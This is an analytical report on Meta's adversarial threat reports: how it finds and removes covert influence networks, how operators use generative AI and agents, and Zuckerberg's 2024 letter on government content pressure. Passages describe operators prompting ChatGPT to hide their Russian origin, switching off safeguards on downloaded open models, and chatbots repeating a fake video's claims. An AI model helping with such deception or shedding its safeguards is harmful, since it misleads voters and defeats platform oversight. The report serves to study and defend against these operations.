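# Meta's Adversarial Threat Reports and Its Changed Stance on Government Content Pressure

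## How Meta finds, removes and reports covert influence networks

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has reported since 2017 on the covert influence operations it removes from its services. These are organised efforts to sway public debate for a strategic goal while hiding who is behind them. Their operators may post as dozens of invented Americans, or pay a marketing firm's staff to pose as ordinary voters. From 2022 Meta gathered its findings in quarterly "adversarial threat reports", and since December 2025 it has issued them twice a year.

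In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote to Representative Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, that the Biden administration had been wrong to press the company over posts about COVID-19. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States, a programme in which independent news organisations rated posts for accuracy. The programme stopped there that April. Both the letter and the announcement concerned what posts say, whereas Meta removes influence networks under a rule about who is speaking. That rule covers networks of fake accounts even if all their posts are true, but not a person who posts a false claim under their own name. Whether Meta can work with governments against the networks and still refuse their requests about lawful posts depends largely on how well this distinction works in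 practice.

### A rule about identity

Meta calls the offence coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB), and its definition has changed. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) for the last quarter of 2024 defined CIB as "coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal", with fake accounts at the centre. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (March 2026) defines it as networks of accounts and Pages that work together to mislead people with false identities. The newer definition leaves out public debate and, read literally, would also cover a ring of romance scammers, though Meta reports on scams separately.

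In both versions, Meta says that its investigators judge behavior rather than content and treat foreign and domestic networks alike. Some cases support this. In late 2025 Meta removed a network that addressed people in Pakistan and that it attributed to the public relations wing of Pakistan's military. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) includes a Russian-run network that promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative. Meta acted because the accounts promoting the articles were fake, although nobody disputed the articles themselves.

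Meta still uses content to help find these networks. By early 2025 the operators of Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation, had cut the links and most of the text from their ads, which Meta thought was an attempt to escape automated detection of links and keywords. The claim therefore holds in a narrower form than Meta's slogan suggests, since the offence is false identity but content can be one of the clues.

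The terms are also imprecise. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020), an academic study, leaves open how many accounts it takes to make an effort "coordinated", and points out that a single deceptive account may be inauthentic without being coordinated. Party volunteers who all share a post at noon are also coordinating, but without deceiving anyone. In 2020 the researchers knew of no successful attempt to distinguish honest coordination from deceptive coordination automatically, which helps explain why Meta leaves the larger cases to human investigators.

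### From a lead to a takedown

Many of the leads that start Meta's investigations come from its own staff and automated systems. Others come from companies that see a different part of the same operation. OpenAI passed on information that led Meta to a network in Ghana in 2024 and to a Russian one in 2026, and Meta has sent leads to OpenAI in return. Journalists and researchers also supply leads, and public reporting helped Meta investigate a network in Benin that posed as French and posted about French politics. Governments send leads too, although US agencies paused theirs for a time in 2023. Meta says it investigates every outside lead independently and acts only under its own policies. That commitment is important to the question of government influence, but outsiders can do little to check it because Meta does not publish the leads it turns down.

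Investigators then have to show that seemingly unrelated accounts belong together. They combine technical traces, such as shared infrastructure, with patterns of behavior. Careful operators make the traces hard to find by using clean devices and proxy servers, which hide a user's real location. Behavior is harder to disguise. In one Russian network aimed at Hungary, the operators left some Pages dormant for months, then renamed them all at the same moment, just before the campaign started.

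Meta's attributions of responsibility vary in precision. Sometimes Meta names an institution, as with the Pakistani military. It traced the Benin network to a consulting firm but could not identify any client. It lists another network as originating in France and Spain, though it judges that the freelancers behind it probably worked for Russian individuals. In many cases, it attributes a network only to "individuals in" a country.

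Meta then removes the whole network's accounts, Pages, Groups and ads. It may also block the operators' websites from being shared on its apps, and it sometimes bans the firm involved and sends it a cease-and-desist letter. Afterwards, Meta publishes how many accounts it removed, how many followers they had, how much they spent on ads and whom they targeted. It also posts threat indicators, which are technical traces that others can search for, in a public repository. For the Benin network, these included the address of a website that mimicked Kamala Harris's campaign site. Meta cautions that sharing such a link does not by itself make someone part of the operation. Vetted researchers can study the removed posts in a separate archive.

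The last stage has no end date. Operators come back, and Meta looks for them with automated tools and by hand.

### An Iranian network, stage by stage

In March 2026, Meta described one network in unusual detail. The network had 8 Facebook accounts, 2 Pages and 294 Instagram accounts. It operated from Iran and mostly targeted English speakers in the United States, though an earlier, smaller part targeted Iraq. It bought no ads. About 15 accounts followed its Pages, and about 41,000 followed at least one of its Instagram accounts.

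Meta's investigators describe such a case using what they call a kill chain, the sequence of steps an operation must complete, from opening accounts to surviving a takedown. This lets defenders look for the earliest point at which they could have stopped the operation, and lets teams at different companies compare findings.

The operation began in 2024 on X, where dozens of fake accounts posing as US residents shared one another's posts, and later expanded to Instagram. Its operators took care to hide their location, but Meta's internal investigation found signals that tied the accounts to people in Iran.

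*Disguising assets.* The operators created two tiers of fake personas. The first was a small group of "creators" with jobs, interests and life stories, including an American political scientist with a doctorate, a women's rights activist and an Albanian cartoonist. The operators used several AI-generated photographs of each creator to make them more believable. The second tier was a larger group of simpler "amplifiers".

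*Targeted engagement.* The creators criticised Israel and US foreign policy. They often did this by resharing posts from real pro-Palestinian figures with a new caption and tagging those figures, probably hoping they would share the posts back. The amplifiers liked and commented on the posts to make them look popular.

*Enabling longevity.* After Meta removed the network, the operators quickly returned with a method that took less effort. They gave up elaborate personas and original posts and opened new accounts that did little except comment. Some tried to hijack conversations about protests and the government crackdown inside Iran. Others posed as Americans and stayed mostly silent, perhaps as a reserve. Meta's automated systems caught some of the new accounts, and its staff removed the others they could link to them.

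Meta says it caught the Iranian network early, when engagement from real communities was negligible. But the network was new only to Meta's apps. It had been running on X since 2024, and its 41,000 followers are a lot for an operation with so little engagement. Many of them may have been fake. In the Ghana case, about 880,000 accounts followed the network on Instagram, and Meta suspected purchased engagement because the vast majority were outside Ghana. Meta gave no such breakdown for the Iranian network, so readers can't verify that its engagement was negligible.

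Iranian operators have kept using fake personas despite takedowns. In August 2026, Meta disclosed a network of 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts that posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities. About 79,400 accounts followed the network on Instagram, according to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026).

### What the reports count

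Meta's list of its disclosures starts with a post on "information operations" in September 2017. Through 2018 and 2019 the company announced takedowns one at a time, and in March 2020 it began publishing monthly summaries. The title *Adversarial Threat Report* first appeared in December 2021, and the quarterly series began in April 2022. The last quarterly edition came out in May 2025. In December 2025 Meta covered the second and third quarters in a single edition and moved to two reports a year. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the change to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to file transparency reports every six months.

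At the same time, the reports expanded to cover fraud, cartels, "nudify" apps, terrorist groups and spyware vendors as well as influence networks. Meta promises only a selection of cases on the other subjects, but it says it aims for comprehensive coverage of the CIB networks it disrupts.

The new titles are misleading about when Meta removed the networks. The March 2026 edition is labelled "First Half 2026", and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes it as covering "the first part of 2026", but its CIB section includes only networks that Meta removed in the fourth quarter of 2025. The "Second Half" edition of August 2026 deals mainly with the first half of that year. Readers who date a network by the report's title will therefore place it about half a year too late. Under the slower schedule, a network removed in January 2026 could also go unreported until late August, after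 the Hungarian and Armenian elections that feature in the August edition. Other companies may have had private leads much sooner than the public learned of the network.

Meta also keeps a running total of networks by country of origin. The earlier figures below come from *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024), which Nick Clegg wrote while he was Meta's president of global affairs. The later figures come from the August 2026 report.

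| Origin | End of 2024 | August 2026 | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 39 | 53 | 14 |
| Iran | 31 | 41 | 10 |
| China | 11 | 14 | 3 |

The country totals count only the influence operations Meta caught, so they don't reliably show which countries run the most. A country's total rises when its operators become more active, but also when they get careless, when Meta assigns more investigators to the region, or when another company sends a useful tip. Outsourcing also makes an operation's origin harder to identify, as the freelancers in France and Spain illustrate. The totals count a network with 200 followers the same as one that reaches millions, and they leave out deceptive networks that Meta removes under other rules.

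### Doppelganger and the limits of removal

Doppelganger has tested this process for longer than any other network. Meta first reported on it in September 2022, when it centered on websites that imitated real news outlets. By 2023 the imitated outlets included The Washington Post and Fox News, according to the public radio station WQCS (2023). Meta attributed the operation to two Russian companies, Structura National Technology and the Social Design Agency. The EU sanctioned both in 2023, and the US Treasury did in 2024. Meta has exposed more than 6,000 of the operation's web domains, but Clegg conceded that the operators quickly replaced many of them.

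The pressure changed the operation. By late 2024 its operators had stopped posting links on Meta's apps and were buying ads that showed a picture with a few words. Meta's staff called these "memes to nowhere" because they led to no website and built no following. In late January 2026 even this activity stopped. It resumed in March with a new target, Hungary, ahead of its election, and by late May it was targeting France and Germany again.

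Meanwhile, the organisations behind Doppelganger had started separate, smaller campaigns. The Social Design Agency ran invented news brands for audiences in the EU and Ukraine. ANO Dialog, a state-linked body founded by Moscow's city government, used 25 Facebook accounts, 13 Pages and 13 Instagram accounts to support a pro-Russian billionaire's party before Armenia's election in June 2026. It also worked with a Russian PR firm on a campaign built around opinion polls with leading questions, and the operators advertised the results as neutral statistics. Meta concluded that disruption displaces threats but rarely eliminates them.

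Meta has been more confident about Doppelganger's ads. In February 2025 and again in August 2026, it stated that its systems quickly detect and block them, typically before anyone sees them. Outside researchers can test part of this claim because Meta's public database of ads, the Ad Library, has shown since August 2023 how many people in the EU each ad reached. *Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) used more than 8,000 Doppelganger ads that ran in France, Germany, Poland and Italy between August 2023 and October 2024, and thousands of leaked files from the Social Design Agency, including 452 cartoons by its artists. Software that recognises images even after small alterations matched 76 of the cartoons to 360 of the ads, which ties those ads to the agency far more firmly than a similarity of style could.

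Many of these ads reached people. Five that followed a leaked brief on homeless children in France reached over 180,000 French users in January 2024. On 3 April 2024, two weeks after the US sanctions, Meta delivered two ads with cartoons that the agency had drawn the day before, one to about 11,300 French users and the other to about 9,200. Bouchaud and colleagues also estimated what Meta earned from the ads after the EU sanctions, by applying prices from the agency's 2022 screenshots to the later ads. The result is about $330,000 in the body of their study and about $338,000 in its summary. Their two figures for clicks, 192,000 and 123,000, are much further apart, so the click estimate deserves little weight.

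The 8,000 ads show that for more than a year a well-known operation under sanctions kept getting ads past Meta's review, some of which reached six-figure audiences. They do not quite refute Meta's claim, because "typically" refers to a share of all attempts and the Ad Library shows only the ads that ran. If the operators tried hundreds of thousands of times, 8,000 successes would be a small fraction, but Meta has not published the number of attempts, so outsiders cannot work out the rate. The outside count also stops in October 2024, a few months before Meta's first statement. The leaked files offer Meta some support. In June 2024 the agency's staff complained in a meeting that political ads had become impossible in Germany, though they still saw "loopholes" in France, Italy and Poland.

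Counts by outside researchers also have weaknesses. Another study of the same four countries, covered by Euronews (2024), found at least 98 Doppelganger-related ads, so the count depends heavily on how researchers search. Meta's ad library keeps ads for seven years if the advertiser declares them as political, but Bouchaud and colleagues found that Doppelganger's undeclared ads vanished from it a year after they ran. *The Enforcement Gap* (2026), Alliance4Europe's study of political advertising in Hungary's 2026 election, reports that the library does not distinguish ads Meta removed from ads that simply expired. The study was not specifically about Doppelganger, but it found the same problem with campaigns that return after removal. When advertisers relaunched a removed campaign from a new page, nothing in the outcome suggested that Meta had connected the two.

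### How many people the networks reach

Followers and ads are proxies for how many people saw the posts, which is what matters. Only the platform has that data. The best use of it so far is *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study by academics and Meta researchers in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The study counted views on Facebook and Instagram among American adults from June 2020 to February 2021. On Facebook, a view meant that a post was visible on the screen for more than a quarter of a second.

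The data covered 49 networks, 13 of which Meta had removed for coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB). The other 36 were businesses that used political content to attract people, usually to websites where the owners earned money from clicks. Together the networks reached at least 37 million people on Facebook (15% of its active American adult users) and 3 million on Instagram (2%).

Three networks accounted for over 70% of the people reached, while eight had fewer than 1,000 viewers each on Facebook. The network with the largest reach was run by Rally Forge, an American marketing firm working for the conservative group Turning Point USA. Its fake profiles of US citizens published posts that reached 13.4 million Facebook users. Only 1.3 million of them saw the posts directly from the network's accounts. The rest saw them because real users outside the network had shared them. Clegg's statement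 that most networks "struggled to build authentic audiences" can be true of nearly all of them and still leave out the few that account for most of the exposure.

The businesses reached 27.7 million Facebook users, compared with 15.3 million for the CIB networks. Meta discloses its takedowns of CIB networks but often does not disclose its removals of the businesses' networks, so the public record omits the larger part of the audience. One such network, which ProPublica investigated with Columbia University's Tow Center, had placed roughly 100,000 misleading ads on election and social issues over several years.

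Seeing this material does not mean being influenced by it. Among survey participants who saw any of it in the weeks before the election, it made up on average 0.3% of the political content they viewed on Facebook. Appel and colleagues also found that people who had seen posts from two of the profit-seeking networks were worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who had not. Most of that difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age, politics, media habits and similar traits. They warn against reading this as proof of an effect or of its absence.

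The academics regard 37 million as a lower bound because Meta may have missed some networks and had not kept all the data on others, and because the count leaves out comments, which Rally Forge used heavily. Before the same election, campaigns based in Eastern Europe were reaching 140 million Americans a month, according to an internal Facebook document described in Hoptown Chronicle's *Facebook's algorithms fueled massive foreign propaganda campaigns during the 2020 election*, which relied on reporting by Technology Review. The two numbers cover different sets of networks, both chosen inside the company. For the 2026 study, Meta identified every network and decided which accounts belonged to it. The academics repeatedly asked how it had done this but received only a limited explanation.

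## What the reports show about AI-generated content

Meta first noticed AI-generated content in influence networks in 2019, when operators gave fake accounts profile photos made with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an early type of image generator. Each photo showed a person who did not exist, so nobody could trace it to a stolen original. For some years, operators used AI for little more than creating these faces and translating occasional posts. Meta has barely changed its conclusion about whether AI helps operators escape detection, even though its account of how much they use AI has changed almost completely.

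### From "incremental" gains to every network

In August 2024 Meta judged that AI gave operators "only incremental productivity and content-generation gains", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Fends Off AI-Aided Deception as US Election Nears*. Clegg repeated that judgment in December 2024.

A year later, Meta reported in its *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (December 2025) that many of the networks it had removed were at least testing AI. One network in India, aimed at Indian audiences, used AI for profile photos, biographies, images, captions and comments. It had 59 Facebook accounts, 11 Pages and 152 Instagram accounts, and about 102,100 accounts followed its Pages. Someone who could write a good prompt could now do work that had once required a cartoonist, a writer and a translator. Even so, Meta had "yet to see AI enable a step change" in operators' ability to evade detection,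 and it had not seen the savings make operations more successful.

The next big change came in August 2026, when Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) identified generative AI in every influence network it described. It also found operators using AI to create matching photos, videos and writings for invented people. Some used software that wrote and posted material with little human effort. AI-generated video had spread from state-linked operators to firms for hire, although forensic analysis could still identify most of the examples Meta reviewed.

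The finding that "every network" used AI is good evidence that AI has spread to nearly all operators, but not that most of them depend on it. It counts an operation with one AI-generated profile photo the same as one that automates its content production. In two of the nine shorter case summaries, Meta does not say what the operators used AI for.

### The 2024 election figure

In his review of the 2024 elections, Clegg wrote that "ratings on AI content related to elections, politics and social topics" made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation, the best-known figure on this subject. It covers the election periods in the United States, Bangladesh, Indonesia, India, Pakistan, France, the United Kingdom, South Africa, Mexico and Brazil, and the European Parliament election. The ratings came from Meta's fact-checking partners, according to Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat*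 (2024).

At the start of 2024, many people were predicting a flood of political deepfakes. If one had reached Facebook and Instagram, fact-checkers would probably have spent much of their time on it, and the figure suggests they did not. This is useful evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but it supports few other conclusions.

One problem with the figure is that the AI content had to concern elections, politics or social topics, while the total apparently included misinformation on any subject. If half of all fact-checked misinformation had been about health cures and celebrities, AI's share of the political half would have been up to twice the published figure. Clegg gave neither the underlying counts nor a breakdown by country.

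The figure also counts ratings rather than views, so a fake that reached ten million people could count the same as one that reached a hundred. It leaves out anything the fact-checkers did not pick up or did not recognise as AI-generated. Most importantly, it is of little use for measuring AI use by covert networks, because an AI-generated profile photo or an AI-written comment praising a government contains no claim that a fact-checker could rate as false. Meta cannot repeat the measurement for the United States, where it has since ended fact-checking.

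Clegg also said that Meta's own image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of the leading candidates or President Biden in the month before the US election. That shows demand for such pictures, but many of the requests may have been jokes, and people who wanted a deepfake could use another company's tool.

### Three networks that used AI heavily

Meta's 2026 reports describe three operations in enough detail to show what AI did for them. The figures are Meta's.

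| Network | Removed | Followers | Ad spending | Origin of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistani military's media wing | 23 Facebook accounts, 8 Pages, 14 Instagram accounts | About 64,000 (Pages), 5,000 (Instagram) | About $3,000 | Another company, unnamed |
| Israel-based network for hire | 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages, 1,044 Instagram accounts | About 32,500 (Pages), 248,000 (Instagram) | About $100 | Meta's own investigation |
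| "International Burke Institute" (Russia) | 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages, 8 Instagram accounts | About 200 (Pages), 200 (Instagram) | About $6,400 | OpenAI |

The Pakistani network promoted the central government and national unity to audiences at home. Its fake accounts posed as residents, journalists and activists from Balochistan, a province with a long-running separatist insurgency. Meta found that the operators used AI to identify potential targets, write posts and comments in English, Urdu and other languages, and help build a website. They also generated lifelike video "journalists" who appeared in interviews on the network's Pages. But for many of the profile photos, they stole pictures of real people in regional dress.

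The Israel-based network used AI to mass-produce comments by connecting its software to an AI company's API, which lets one program send requests to another. Hundreds of automated fake accounts then posted comments relevant to the posts they appeared under. This made the network's main accounts look popular, which can lead a platform to show their posts to more people. Meta thinks the operators probably worked for several clients. They attacked candidates before France's 2026 municipal elections, spread anti-government messages in Iran and Angola, and aimed a small cluster of accounts at New York's mayoral race. The network's own 1,044 Instagram accounts could make up only a small fraction of its 248,000 followers there, but Meta does not state how many of the others were real people.

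The Burke Institute was a supposed think tank in Israel with an index that purportedly measured how independent countries were. Meta found that its operators had invented analysts, investigative journalists and former officials on Instagram, each with AI-generated photos and matching videos of them speaking to the camera. The operators also posted fabricated papers by fictitious authors on real academic hosting sites.

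OpenAI investigated the same operation, and its findings make AI look less central. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the company reports that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the institute. The articles on the institute's website did not come from OpenAI's models. Of the 36 that OpenAI sampled, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong name. One article on migration was attributed to an Australian professor of food science. Another text referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", apparently because someone had machine-translated the Slavic word for "traffic light".

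Jessica Brandt, a former head of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, found that the institute had listed at least three current and former experts from her think tank, the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of the institute. Brandt writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the institute responded with an unsigned statement disputing press coverage of OpenAI's findings.

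Meta and OpenAI also reported different audience figures for the operation. Meta counted about 200 followers on Facebook Pages and about 200 on Instagram, while OpenAI found related Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Both companies' figures are correct, but anyone who read only Meta's would think the operation had almost no followers.

### Why Meta says its defenses hold

Meta credits its exposure of networks that use AI to its usual focus on behavior, technical traces and links between accounts, which it considers hard to mask entirely. AI can give an invented analyst a flawless face and perfect English, but a person or a program still has to open the account, log in from somewhere, run a Page and pay for ads. The Burke Institute's operators, for example, paid for ads in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales, an odd mix for a think tank in Israel. Meta has not disclosed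 whether the payments helped to expose them. In another case from August 2026, a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria used a language model to write original articles for its fake news sites, but some of its accounts posted identical messages within a very short time of one another, which Meta treated as a sign of automation.

This reasoning is sound but limited, because the evidence for it comes only from networks that Meta caught. If AI had helped some operators avoid detection altogether, their networks would be missing from the reports, which would look much as they do now. A fairer test would need networks that someone else found first, or a trial in which outsiders built AI-run networks and Meta tried to find them. The reports include no such trial.

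The claim is also weaker because information from another company led Meta to two of the three networks above. Behavior and technical traces may well have helped Meta map those networks once it knew where to look, but the two cases do not show that it would have found them on its own.

Some evidence suggests that there are more ambitious systems that have not appeared in Meta's case studies. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) describes documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, about a "Smart Propaganda System". Its AI-generated personas were meant to build psychological profiles of their targets and adapt their messages as they went, and one internal file reportedly covered 117 members of the US Congress. The documents are weak evidence that the system worked, because companies can exaggerate what their products do. They do show that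 the public would know little about such a system if takedowns were its only source of information.

In August 2026, Meta described defenders' advantage as "real, but likely not indefinite", because AI agents can plan and carry out a series of tasks on their own. It had not yet seen hostile operators use agents extensively at scale.

Three weeks later, The New York Times reported that operators in Iran, China and Israel had done something close to it (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*). US officials and security researchers told the newspaper that hundreds of agents had opened networks of fake accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts. The officials, who spoke anonymously, called the campaigns crude. Their account does not strictly contradict Meta, whose report mainly covered the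 first half of the year and did not rule out smaller trials. But it affects Meta's argument more than better photos or videos would, because agents automate the accounts' behavior as well as their content. A program that can give each account its own habits could remove some of the patterns that investigators look for. The Indian network had already begun to give its fake accounts such habits by having them post about hobbies and studies.

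### Leads in both directions

OpenAI can see what an operator asks ChatGPT for, in which language and how often, while Meta can see what appears on its apps, who follows it and who pays to promote it.

The Burke Institute case began at OpenAI, whose investigators saw people prompting ChatGPT in Russian for comments in English and asking it to hide any linguistic hint that the users were Russian. One of them also requested logos for a dozen Telegram channels. OpenAI shared what it knew with Meta, which found the accounts on Facebook and Instagram and the videos of invented analysts.

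In another case, Meta removed 37 Facebook accounts and 29 Pages that operators in Russia used to target Angola, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. About 30,000 accounts followed the Pages. The operators posed as local news sources and used AI for their branding and some of their propaganda. Meta shared its findings with OpenAI, which did its own investigation and removed the same network from its services.

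Such exchanges become more important when operators divide their work among several companies' models, as Meta says they often do. Requests to design a logo, shorten a paragraph or translate a comment are each innocent on their own. If one company receives the first request and a competitor receives the others, neither has much reason to suspect anything. The results appear together only when the operators publish them, so a social media company may recognise an operation that several AI companies have missed. Brandt wants AI companies to publish regular threat reports, as social media companies do, so that journalists and other firms can also use the leads.

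Open models limit how much Meta can learn from AI developers. The campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues describe ran on Chinese models that anyone can download and modify, and in most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards. When operators run a model on their own machines, its developer has no record of their prompts and therefore has no leads to share. Meta would then have to rely more on its own detection while AI agents make detection harder.

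### Cheaper, or also more persuasive?

Researchers largely agree that AI has made influence operations cheaper. They disagree about whether it has made the operations more effective, partly because they define effectiveness differently.

Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but she considers their effect on public opinion unsettled. She also describes uses that never appear on a social network, such as Iranian state propagandists using Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, similarly warned in Bloomberg's *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) that AI can help operators plan and choose their audiences.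 Meta usually sees only the results of such planning, so its reports probably understate this use of AI.

Experiments leave little doubt that AI can persuade people. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute that compared leading models with champion debaters and professional political canvassers. Across nearly 20,000 text conversations on policy issues, the models moved people's views about 5 points further than the human experts. King's College London's *Weaponising AI* reports that in experiments around the US, Canadian and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025, conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences more than video ads typically do.

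Yet Tadepalli found no evidence of comparable persuasion outside such studies. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), Oxford researcher Felix Simon also says that real-world influence may be harder to achieve. Much of the gap is due to the setting. People in an experiment have agreed to read what the AI writes, while the networks in Meta's reports mostly post comments, images and short videos that people can scroll past. Operators who contact people directly may get no answer. The Iranian network that Meta disclosed in August 2026 messaged prominent politicians and news outlets to propose joint posts, but a spokesperson said none of the attempts succeeded, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). The experiments would become more relevant if operators used agents to hold long private conversations,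 roughly as GoLaxy's documents describe.

Public engagement figures are consistent with this. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found that some AI-enabled campaigns rely on mass-produced, low-quality posts that attract minimal engagement. Its report *Cheap Tricks* also notes that AI lets campaigns grow quickly, so poor results do not necessarily deter operators. Two Six Technologies, a US contractor, measured three years of posts by inauthentic Russian and Chinese accounts in *More Sophistication, Less Slop*. The typical account received one reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. Each year, however, about 15 pro-Russian accounts had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 reactions per post. Those averages are still modest, but the concentration of engagement resembles the 2020 data, in which a few networks accounted for most of the exposure. An average across all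 AI-assisted accounts could therefore obscure the few with large audiences.

Persuasion may also be the wrong thing to measure. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University studied Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spreads fabricated stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. They followed the stories through social media and into Google searches. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that Russian operations now try to change what people talk about, and rarely what they believe. A story can change what people talk about even if most of those who look it up decide it is false.

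Such stories can also reach people through chatbots. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee, James Talarico, of misconduct. The video had links to Russia, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated falsehoods from it, according to Brandt's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. A voter who asked a chatbot about Talarico could see the accusation without seeing a fake account, and Meta could not have prevented that by removing a network from Facebook or Instagram.

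## Government pressure, government tips and Zuckerberg's letter

When OpenAI sends Meta a lead about a covert network, Meta can ignore it with little risk. Meta may find a lead from a US agency harder to refuse, because the government can also sue, regulate and prosecute the company.

Officials contact Meta for two different reasons. An agency may pass on a tip that certain people or accounts seem to be working covertly for a foreign state. Officials may also urge Meta to remove or demote lawful posts, usually because they think the posts are false or dangerous. This is known as jawboning. Only a tip gives Meta something to check against its rule on false identity.

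### The COVID-19 posts of 2021

Facebook was already moderating posts about COVID-19 under President Trump. In April 2020, it began warning users who had shared misinformation about the virus, according to the Associated Press' *Zuckerberg says the White House pressured Facebook to 'censor' some COVID-19 content*. In February 2021, less than three weeks after Joe Biden took office, it expanded the list of false claims it would remove. Until late May, that list included the claim that the virus was man-made.

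Over the following months, White House staff repeatedly asked Facebook why posts discouraging vaccination stayed up and how far they spread. In emails that later emerged in court, officials accused the company of hiding information. Andy Slavitt, a White House adviser on the pandemic, told Facebook in March that officials were considering their options.

The dispute became public in July. Press secretary Jen Psaki said the administration was "flagging problematic posts for Facebook", which the House Oversight Committee (2024) later cited against the administration. Biden said that platforms were "killing people". A week later, Clegg wrote to Surgeon General Vivek Murthy on Facebook's behalf, listing steps the company had just taken, including removing 17 more Pages, Groups and Instagram accounts tied to a dozen prominent opponents of vaccination.

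That month Clegg also asked colleagues why Facebook had removed claims that the virus was man-made instead of labelling or demoting them. One replied that the company had been under pressure from the administration and others to do more, and that it shouldn't have removed the claims. The exchange, which the House Judiciary Committee released in 2023, is good evidence that pressure affected at least one policy, but "others" could include journalists, health experts and members of Congress. The Biden White House also cannot have caused Facebook's whole policy on COVID-19 claims, because the company began removing some false ones in 2020, before Biden took office.

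### What the letter says

In his letter to Jordan dated 26 August 2024, Zuckerberg wrote that senior officials, including some in the White House, had "repeatedly pressured" Meta for months to censor certain COVID-19 content, including humour and satire. He added that they had "expressed a lot of frustration" when Meta's teams disagreed, which implies that Meta refused at least some requests. The letter does not name an official, identify a post or describe a threat.

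*Zuckerberg blasts Biden administration for pressuring Meta to censor COVID content* (Pringle, 2024) quotes Zuckerberg's statement that it was "our decision whether or not to take content down". He accepted responsibility for changes Meta made to its enforcement "in the wake of this pressure", but did not quite say that the pressure caused them. He called the pressure wrong and regretted that Meta had not been "more outspoken about it". He also thought Meta had made some choices it would not make today, but did not specify which.

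Zuckerberg also wrote in the letter that Meta should not compromise its content standards because of pressure "from any administration in either direction", and that it was ready to push back if it was pressured again.

Without denying the contacts, the White House replied that it had "encouraged responsible actions to protect public health and safety" and that companies should consider their effects on Americans "while making independent choices about the information they present". Both sides therefore agreed that Meta had made the decisions, but disagreed about whether officials should have pushed so hard.

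House Republicans drew stronger conclusions. The Judiciary Committee's Republicans posted that Zuckerberg had admitted that the "Biden-Harris Admin" pressured Facebook to censor Americans, that Facebook did censor them, and that it "throttled" a story about Hunter Biden's laptop. Tom Emmer, the House majority whip, called the pressure "an intentional assault on our First Amendment rights", according to The Hill's *House Republicans take victory lap over Mark Zuckerberg letter*. Two weeks later Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee, cited the letter when she asked the White House for its communications with social media companies about suppressing information. Representative Dan Meuser replied to Zuckerberg that Meta's own conduct could "easily be construed as election interference" (Office of Rep. Meuser, 2024).

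### The laptop story

According to Zuckerberg, the FBI warned Meta about a potential Russian disinformation operation concerning the Biden family and Burisma, a Ukrainian gas company on whose board Biden's son Hunter had served. The warning came during the Trump administration. Then, in October 2020, the New York Post published corruption allegations based on files from a laptop that Hunter Biden had left at a repair shop. Meta sent the story to its fact-checkers and demoted it while waiting for their answer.

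Racket News' *Zuckerberg Defies the Borg* quotes Zuckerberg's admission in the letter that the reporting "was not Russian disinformation" and that Meta should not have demoted it. Meta has since stopped demoting stories in the United States while fact-checkers review them.

The FBI had good reason to be alert, because Russian military hackers had stolen and leaked Democratic emails in 2016. But as Zuckerberg describes it, the warning was about a subject, and a genuine New York Post story on that subject then looked suspicious. Meta responded to the security warning by restricting content. Its rule on false identity could not have applied to the Post, which was publishing under its own name.

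Zuckerberg does not say that the FBI mentioned the article or requested any action, so the episode does not show that the bureau asked for the demotion. Its silence afterwards is harder to defend, because an agency that has led a company to expect a forgery can affect what people read by refusing to correct that impression. The FBI had held the laptop since December 2019, and The Washington Times (2024), in an article hostile to the bureau, wrote that officials knew it was authentic but declined to tell Facebook. Laura Dehmlow, an FBI official who worked on foreign influence, later testified to the House Judiciary Committee that she had answered "no comment" when Facebook asked about the laptop.

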